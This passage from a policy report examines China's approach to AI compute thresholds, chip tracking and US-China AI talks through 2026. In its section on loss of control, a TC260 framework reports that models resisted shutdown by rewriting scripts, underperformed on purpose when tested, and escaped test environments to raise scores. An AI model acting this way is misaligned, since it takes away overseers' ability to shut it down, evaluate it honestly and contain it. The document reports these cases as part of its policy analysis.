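WAICO's defenders have several reasonable replies. China has one vote among 38. Officials cited by Xinhua say members remain free to work with other countries, and many do. Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia all have close economic ties with American technology companies. Western countries have also shaped many standards through organisations they dominate, and few people in those countries consider that illegitimate. But these replies mostly concern formal rights. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai,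 rents Chinese computing power and builds on Chinese open models will tend to adopt Chinese standards even if no one outvotes it. WAICO can therefore both help its members and extend China's influence, and generous help may be China's most effective way to gain influence.

If the critics are right, China could use its influence to support a limit on computing power as easily as to obstruct one. An agreement between the United States and China would eventually have to include other countries. Several WAICO members, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan, are plausible places for large data centres, and Beijing would be better placed than Washington to persuade some of the other members to join such an agreement. But China would first have to want a limit, and nothing in the founding agreement suggests that it does.

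## Computing power in China's own rules and in the dispute over chip tracking

China's domestic rules are a better guide than WAICO's agreement to how Beijing might treat a limit on computing power. A government that already registered large training runs and kept a list of its AI chips would find it easier to accept a treaty requiring either. China does neither yet, although a committee under its internet regulator has proposed a form of registration.

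### A threshold without a number

TC260, a Chinese standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024. In its section on tiered management, the framework proposes to "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in certain industries. All registered systems would need safety protections at every stage from design to maintenance.

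This is a compute threshold without a number, since it puts a duty on the largest systems and bans nothing. It is unclear what the number would count, because "computing capacity" can mean the calculations used to train a model or the speed of the hardware. President Biden's order covered both. Besides its threshold for training runs, it required reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. About 101,000 H100 chips reach that speed at their peak. The Chinese clause could develop into either kind of rule.

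TC260 wrote that it drew up the framework to implement the 2023 Initiative, so it evidently saw no conflict between the Initiative's equal right to develop AI and a duty that falls mainly on developers with a lot of compute. This is probably the best evidence in any official Chinese text that Beijing could accept a compute threshold.

The registration clause is much weaker evidence about a cap. A developer who registers a system is not asking for permission to build it, and a system that has "reached" a threshold may already exist. The committee did not specify who would keep the register or whether that authority could refuse an entry. The framework is also not binding. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the latest version as a yardstick that regulators can measure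 companies against. DataGuidance, a legal research service, treated the 2024 proposals as a summary of possible future law. It expected registration to apply to sectors such as finance, education and healthcare, which would make computing power the less important half of the clause.

It is unclear whether the clause survived into version 2.0, published in September 2025. That version grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Neither SESEC nor *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) mentions registration by computing power among the contents of version 2.0. That doesn't prove that TC260 deleted the clause, but computing power had clearly become less prominent as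 a way of sorting systems.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 names the same three factors in this version's principles and ends the list with 等 ("and so on"), so regulators could still add training compute. A FLOP figure is more likely to appear in the formal standard on classifying and grading AI that TC260 began to organise ten days after publishing version 2.0.

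### Losing control of AI

TC260's account of how people might lose control of AI has become more concrete since 2024. In version 1.0 the committee listed this risk last among the ethical risks. It thought that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. For ethical risks in general it recommended filtering training data to prevent discrimination and adding emergency controls to AI in key sectors, measures that would do little about a system that was copying itself.

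In version 2.0, TC260 added principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which concerns loss of control. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an official explainer, listed the attention to extreme risks among the most important changes. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and companies. This makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a text for foreign diplomats would be, but they also find that it does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

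TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes furthest. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help to build better ones. TC260 considers it an open question whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. It also gives examples from industry reports, without naming the developers:

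- Models refused to stop after a user ordered them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script.
- Models that noticed they were in a test did worse on purpose or hid what they had done.
- Models broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The committee wants China to study "consensus guidelines" (共识性准则) for catastrophic risks from AI, and lists threats to human survival among the risks that call for timely action. The equivalent passage in version 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

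These pages contain most of the premises of an argument for a compute cap, but TC260 draws a different conclusion. Its "first priority" is still innovation, and it favours regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies may try new products and make mistakes. For keeping AI under human control, it repeats the four measures in the Chair's Statement of July, which range from laws to emergency response. Its principles include nothing that, like a cap, would stop a training run.

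### What makes a company file

None of China's main binding rules on AI uses a FLOP figure. The most important, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023. They require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) explains that the first phrase covers services that can influence what the public thinks, such as forums and blogs, and the second covers services that could encourage people to act together. Both phrases are older than chatbots, and neither depends on the size of a model.

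The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model with 10^27 FLOP for its own researchers and have nothing to file, while a start-up with a small public chatbot may face months of tests. This makes sense if the main concern is political speech, and Sheehan and Singer identify control of political content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. But a regulator worried about loss of control would put the stricter requirements on the laboratory, because a powerful model can be dangerous even if only the laboratory's researchers use it.

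Chinese regulators use numerical thresholds in their AI rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the test-score thresholds in a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, as a sign that regulators are willing to base standards on what models can do. The 2024 technical document that preceded the standard required at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable, and required the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring an assessment of AI companions and other human-like services once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly digest from a state engineering centre for industrial security.

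| Text | Binding? | What brings a system under it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | A public service in China; filing if it can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | A public generative AI service |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Yes | A service that imitates a person |
| Safety framework 1.0, 2024 | No | Computing and reasoning capacity above an unstated threshold, or use in certain industries |
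| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | No | Graded by setting, level of intelligence, scale of use "and so on" |

China is preparing more binding rules on AI. In September 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI. But an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added requirements on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety assessment, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard for AI agents. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on a general AI Law, according to a later issue of Geopolitechs.

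An AI Law would be the natural place for a compute threshold. A group of Chinese law professors proposed something similar in a March 2024 model law, which would treat foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use as "critical" AI with extra duties. Other scholars oppose a single law. *AI Governance in Higher Education* cites Ding (2024) for the view that China should keep regulating AI by context and adapt as it goes. The government has not published a draft law that would settle whether to include such a threshold.

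China could adopt a compute threshold quickly. The Cyberspace Administration has already handled filings for hundreds of generative AI services, and so few Chinese developers are capable of a 10^25 FLOP training run that officials could contact each one directly. Verifying what developers report would be harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing compute thresholds, including those in the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, rely on developers' own figures and that no government has an independent technical means of checking them. China would therefore not be behind other governments if it started with self-reporting. A developer could also stay below a threshold by splitting a run across several sites, or by training a new model on the output of a larger one.

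### The national totals

China's industry ministry publishes figures for the country's computing power in exaFLOPS (10^18 operations a second). At the end of 2024 the official total was 280 exaFLOPS, of which 90 were "intelligent" computing power from AI chips. The rest came mostly from ordinary servers, with some from supercomputers. The ministry put intelligent computing power alone at 788 exaFLOPS at the end of June 2025, and in January 2026 it announced a figure of more than 1,590.

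A change in numerical precision could explain the whole jump in China's reported AI computing power in the first half of 2025. The figure of 788 is for 16-bit numbers, whereas the older series seems to have used 32-bit numbers, which many AI chips handle far more slowly. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. China did not install nearly eight times its existing AI computing power in those six months, and a foreign reader who compared the totals from year to year without noticing the change would overestimate how fast it was building.

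If the January figure also uses 16-bit numbers, it converts easily:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

An inspector could learn very little about actual chips from this, because the ministry does not publish a breakdown by model, owner or address. A treaty inventory would need all three, preferably with serial numbers, so that an inspector could compare the racks in a building with the list.

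The figures depend largely on what data centre operators and provincial authorities report. The ministry has been linking provincial monitoring platforms into a national one, and ten provincial-level regions had connected by August 2025. Officials designed this system to plan investment and match spare capacity with customers. A local government that has subsidised a computing centre has reason to overstate its size, and a company that bought smuggled Nvidia chips has reason not to disclose them. Neither problem matters much to the ministry, which wants a rough idea of progress.

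The totals also describe only computing centres in use, so they would leave out chips still in warehouses, and they are unlikely to include military clusters. They leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. A treaty could count those chips in the country where they are located, but only if that country had joined.

Even a small error in the total could hide enough chips to break a compute cap. One per cent of 1,590 exaFLOPS is about 16,000 H100s, and a hidden site with 10,000 could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in just over three days. Nobody has needed the ministry's statistics to be accurate to within one per cent, and they are surely less accurate than that.

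The Chinese state probably knows much more about the chips in its data centres than it publishes. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Enforcing this instruction requires knowing which chips are in which building. Large data centres also go through an official review of their energy use before construction. Beijing could therefore compile a reasonable declaration for publicly funded sites, though private clusters would take longer. Foreign inspectors would still have to test the declaration.

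### The summons of Nvidia

The dispute over tracking chips began with American attempts to stop smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would have to report chips found anywhere other than their intended location, and the Commerce Department would study further security mechanisms. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. Both proposals aimed to enforce export controls, and neither would have imposed requirements on chips inside the United States.

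On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with those controls. In its notice, the regulator referred to American legislators' call for tracking functions and to unnamed American AI experts who had said that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and submit evidence.

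Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find them. He was addressing Congress as much as Beijing. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and no official finding of a backdoor in the H20 has become public since.

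The allegation may have been partly a pretext. Two weeks before the summons, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume sales of the H20. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia then told suppliers to stop work on it. Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and a security warning helped persuade them. But the concern had some basis. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. In December, it reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show roughly where a chip was.

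By late 2026 the two governments had not resolved the dispute, and chip tracking was still only proposed in the Senate. Two entries in version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework, China's official catalogue of AI safety risks, apply to American chips. One lists backdoors in chips as a risk that could let attackers alter models, steal weights or hijack training runs. The other, under the same heading, describes export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the supply of chips.

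### What a location check can reveal

The Cyberspace Administration's notice put location tracking and remote shutdown together, but they are very different functions. A location check can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that nobody can easily copy, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

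greatest possible distance (km) = 150 × reply time (milliseconds)

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The check fails if the owner disconnects the chip, so a rule would have to treat long gaps without a reply as suspicious.

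This shows the checker roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. It would help enforce an inventory limit, because inspectors could check whether declared chips were still in the declared region. For a compute cap, it would only narrow the search, since a chip in the right place may still be running a forbidden training run. It also cannot find chips that lack the function, including most of those already installed.

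A remote kill switch would give its operator power over Chinese companies in any dispute, including one unrelated to AI. No government would willingly accept that from a rival, so Beijing's objection to a kill switch is weak evidence of how it views verification.

### From foreign chips to chips of any origin

Chinese officials readily treated even the possibility of tracking as a national security matter, which is discouraging for supporters of limits on computing power. They summoned Nvidia although the American bill was only a draft and the company said that the H20 had no tracking function. A treaty that required tracking in every chip would therefore face considerable suspicion in China. American companies might also be reluctant to accept one, given Reber's argument against built-in controls.

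But everything Beijing objected to in 2025 was one-sided. The United States would have checked chips in China to serve an American export policy, using a mechanism designed by an American company. The Chinese notice did not address checks that both countries agree to and that apply equally to chips in each. China has accepted foreign inspectors under some arms treaties, so it does not reject every outside check.

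The summons was also a demand for verification, because the Cyberspace Administration wanted a foreign company to prove what its chip could not do. The next day People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary calling on Nvidia to provide convincing security proofs to win back trust. Both governments would need the same assurance under a treaty, because any device that reports on a data centre might report more than its owner agreed to. They could let engineers from both sides examine the design and take apart devices chosen at random. Or they could use cameras and gauges outside the chips, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's regime, which avoids the problem of backdoors in chips but brings foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

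Tracking chips made in China would be harder. As Huawei and other Chinese companies replace Nvidia, a location function in American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. To cover the rest, Beijing would have to order its own manufacturers to add one to their chips, and Washington would have to trust that every chip had it. Each government would then be relying on hardware that its rival designed. Beijing has not had to respond publicly to such a proposal, because the American ones cover only American exports.

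## Beijing's answer to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, and its AI dialogue with Washington

In September 2026 the heads of America's leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Beijing, which had been reacting to American export policy in the dispute over chip tracking, now had to respond to something closer to a limit on development.

### "Fear-mongering"

The calls began on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, went further on 12 September, writing in an essay that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety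 slowdown actually pose real* (2026). Within hours Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar steps. In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to keep its chip controls on China.

The Foreign Ministry responded on Monday 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance and were in nobody's interest. Guo also wanted all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". The remarks Xinhua attributes to Guo do not mention a slowdown, Amodei or chips. Xinhua itself added that they followed the executives' calls. When the subject came up again the next day, Guo repeated the formula about the UN as the main channel.

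### What Beijing turned down

Guo's remark could mean that China rejects any slowdown, or only one that leaves American chip controls in place. The wording fits the second reading slightly better, because "confrontation" and "vicious competition" are complaints about Washington's behaviour and have little to do with the speed of research.

The timing also counts against the first reading, that Beijing considers every warning about advanced AI fear-mongering. On the day of Guo's remark, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which has passages on self-improving AI and threats to human survival. Two months earlier, China's own Chair's Statement had advised leading AI companies to be prudent in research.

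State media were much blunter than the ministry. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China and preserving US technological hegemony. Qi described Amodei's essay as aimed at protecting the American lead. Two days later, Global Times accused the companies of wanting to keep their hold on the market, and pointed out that they were still adding computing power and releasing new models. Both articles attack the motives of the people proposing a slowdown, but Global Times conceded that "legitimate safety concerns" needed global discussion.

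Some later reports confuse the Foreign Ministry's response with the comments of experts in Global Times. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to the ministry the experts' charge that the proposals are a scheme to preserve American supremacy. That charge doesn't appear in Guo's published remarks. A party newspaper can publish an accusation that the government would rather not make in its own name, especially a week before Xi Jinping's planned state visit to Washington.

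The suspicion about chip controls is reasonable. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans stop work for three months, their lead shrinks to three months. If chip controls also halve the speed of Chinese progress during the pause, the lead shrinks only to four and a half months. An American executive who wants to slow down without being overtaken has a good reason to want the controls, but a Chinese official sees a proposal that holds China back while the Americans pause. Dropping the controls would not remove the objection that a pause preserves the American lead, because the Americans would still be six months ahead even if both sides stopped for three months.

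American politicians rejected the slowdown more plainly than Guo did. On 13 September, asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep that lead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because it would cost America its edge over China, as Qi reported. Beijing was therefore responding to an essay by a company executive whose own government disagreed with him, not to an American offer to slow down.

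### Gao Wen in Hong Kong

By December the executives had begun to act, which weakened Global Times' charge that the companies were only talking. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, as Faisal reports, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed American legislation under which the government could block risky training and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

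Chinese advisers discussed the essays on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported the exchange the next day, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises its account. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gao thought regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry.

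Gao rejected slowing down as such, and he didn't make that depend on chip controls. But he made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he thought should be restricted. That is a limit on a kind of AI, and it could turn out to be strict. TC260's framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script and broke out of test environments, which looks a lot like going beyond design limits. If Gao meant the exception literally, it might cover some existing models.

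Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If Xue is right, a rule aimed only at dangerous systems will often apply only after somebody has built one. A regulator who wanted to act earlier would need a warning sign visible before training ends, and the planned amount of compute is one of the few available. Neither man is reported to have drawn that conclusion.

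Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people asking for a slowdown, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He offered civil aviation as a model, since it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison may go further than Gong intended. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner to carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and even test flights need permission. Applied to AI, that would mean official approval before release and perhaps before the riskier experiments, which is well beyond what China requires of a laboratory that keeps its models in-house. But aviation rules don't limit how large an aircraft anyone may design, so similar rules for AI would not by themselves limit computing power.

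How far any of this represents the government is uncertain. Gao advises the state but doesn't speak for it. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), left out the argument about slowing down. It quoted Harry Shum, the chair of the host university's council, as saying that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. The omission suggests that Beijing did not want to make "development is paramount" its official reply to Amodei, since its news agency could easily have presented it that way.

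### Chinese scientists who want limits

Other Chinese experts of similar standing have signed statements that go much further than anything said in Hong Kong. Most did so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. The first statement recommended that governments monitor large data centres. The second, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, set out the red lines mentioned earlier, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

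The Beijing statement also asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Six months later, TC260 published a registration clause in nearly the same terms. No public evidence shows that the statement led to the clause, but people whom Chinese officials listen to were clearly discussing the idea. Signatories of statements from the dialogues include Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who chaired the expert group behind China's 2019 AI principles.

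In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement comes closer to a limit on development than any other text with prominent Chinese signatures. It doesn't mention computing power, but a government would probably need to restrict computing power to enforce such a ban.

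Serving officials have been vaguer. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are not under control. Supporters of limits like to quote this, but it supports funding safety research at least as well as it supports a cap, because good brakes let a driver go faster.

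The advisers are divided, and a foreign reader could build a convincing "Chinese view" from either group. The signatures show that a Chinese scientist can publicly support a ban on superintelligence without losing his post, and that the authorities were willing to let such a meeting take place in Beijing. Gao's side has an advantage because its position matches what the state is already doing.

### Geneva and Lima

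Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from both governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs, protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and repeated that the UN should be the main channel. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round while Biden was in office.

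The leaders achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest thing the two countries have jointly said about AI. It is a weak precedent for a limit on compute because it restricts a use of AI that neither side is known to want, costs companies nothing, and provides no way to check compliance.

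### One agreement, two accounts

The Trump administration took up the subject again in 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for talks focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks with the diplomatic phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent said afterwards that he hoped the two sides would agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that run out of control and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

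Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September, and the governments published their results separately.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topic | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
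| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Agenda, as described later | Testing before release, human judgment, alerts | No specific items |

The American entries come from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Bessent's later remarks. The Chinese entries come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese statement covered the whole summit in one page, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called "light on details".

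The difference in name could mislead a reader who knows the safety literature. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the dialogue is not about whether to build machines more capable than people. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted it. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, Trump speaks of 超级智能 (superintelligence), while Xi uses 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI.

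The incident channel is the most concrete result but also the least defined. Neither government has said who will staff it, which incidents count or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In Hong Kong, Gong wanted the two countries to start by agreeing on what an AI accident is.

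The channel would do little to enforce a limit on compute, because nobody would have to report a forbidden training run that caused no accident.

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A crisis line and a real limit on development can therefore come close together. The ban was possible because each side could detect such tests from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Most training runs are like underground tests in that they are hard to detect from a distance. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud by the powers that already had nuclear weapons, and exploded its first device the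 following year.

### The November round

Both governments had promised another meeting in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on 10 November Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, to "advance" the dialogue. A China Daily editorial two days later welcomed the talks but accused Washington of preaching cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips.

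Xi and Trump met on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The clause on human control comes from the 2023 Initiative. This was its most authoritative use so far, because Xi applied it to China and the United States together in a conversation with the American president. But the remark was a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the plan could include AI.

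Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. Xinhua's account contains no such pledge. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include armed forces, so Bessent may have been describing the same exchange more specifically. But both governments published the Lima commitment, while only Washington has made this one public, so it would be unwise to treat it as a promise by Beijing.

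The round seems not to have happened, at least in public. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. A week later Gilad Abiri, a law scholar writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, writes that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, and calls the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Officials may have met privately, but neither side has published a result. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

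### What Washington put on the table

Nobody asked China to discuss limits, so it did not decline to. The Straits Times reported that Bessent's list for the dialogue consisted of sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and alerting each other to serious incidents. All three apply to models that have already been trained. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails at all because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

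Bessent also said that the two countries would go on competing while they talked. After Shenzhen he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In September he had left the question of speed to the companies, saying they could slow down whenever they liked. Officials with these views would have found a cap of 10^26 FLOP at least as hard to accept as Beijing would, and probably harder, since American companies have the chips to exceed it many times over.

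Abiri suggests a next step that both governments might manage. An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the countries should now discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He thinks the main obstacle is an idea that has become US policy. China would find the proposal easier to accept, because it already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment. A compute cap, which stops a training run before there is a model to test, would be a much larger step for both countries.

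## Which kinds of compute limit could be written in China's terms

The United States and China are not known to have discussed a limit on computing power in their AI dialogue, so no Chinese response to one is publicly known. But Chinese officials have written enough about AI to make it possible to draft several limits and check which would contradict the official texts.

### Five recurring themes

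| Theme | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | Texts and speeches of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Equal rights to develop and use AI; equal rules | Not mentioned | Equal rights, opportunities and rules |
| Sovereignty | Obey the customer's laws; no interference | A general principle | "Digital sovereignty" |
| Expansion of compute | Not mentioned | Build it faster worldwide | Affordable services abroad; large clusters |
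| UN primacy | Talks on a UN institution | UN as the "main channel" | Same formula; WAICO in step with the UN |
| Human control | A duty on developers | "Controllability" only | A duty that seems to fall on governments |

China's use of the sovereignty principle has broadened most steadily. In 2023 it concerned the sale of AI products and interference in other countries' affairs. In the 2025 plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed it among the principles for AI governance as a whole, which makes it easier to cite against foreign inspectors. The role China gives the UN has changed least. In September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the new UN Panel and UN Dialogue as "a significant step forward" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

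None of these texts proposes reducing, freezing or capping compute. A drafter would have to base the purpose of a limit on the clause on human control and its form on the clause on equal rules. An invented example might read: "To ensure that AI always remains under human control, and with equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, the parties shall permit no training run above 10^25 FLOP." The wording before "the parties" has a Chinese source. Beijing would find it awkward to object to the principle, and would probably argue about the number, the inspectors and who can change the rule.

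### Five designs and one invented case

Suppose that country A holds 10 million H100-equivalents and country B holds 2 million. These figures are hypothetical, but their 5-to-1 ratio matches the UN Panel's estimate of the American and Chinese shares of computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

| Design | A's chips | B's chips | Best support in Chinese texts | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
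| Freeze on stocks | 10 million | 2 million | None | Equal opportunities; expansion |
| Equal ceiling of 3 million | 3 million | Up to 3 million | Equal rules | Expansion; stable supply chains |
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP per run | 10 million | 2 million | Equal rules; human control | Sovereignty, through inspection |
| Registration above 10^25 FLOP | 10 million | 2 million | Tiered management | Almost none |
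| Pool of a tenth of each stock | 9 million | 1.8 million | Help for poorer countries | Depends on who runs the pool |

**A freeze on chip stocks** would suit A, because B could never catch up by buying or making more chips. B would have to stop building data centres, though in 2025 China asked the whole world to build them. Hidden chips would also help B more than A, since concealing 500,000 chips would add a quarter to B's permitted stock but only a twentieth to A's. A would therefore want to inspect B more closely than B would need to inspect A, and Beijing would see that as discrimination.

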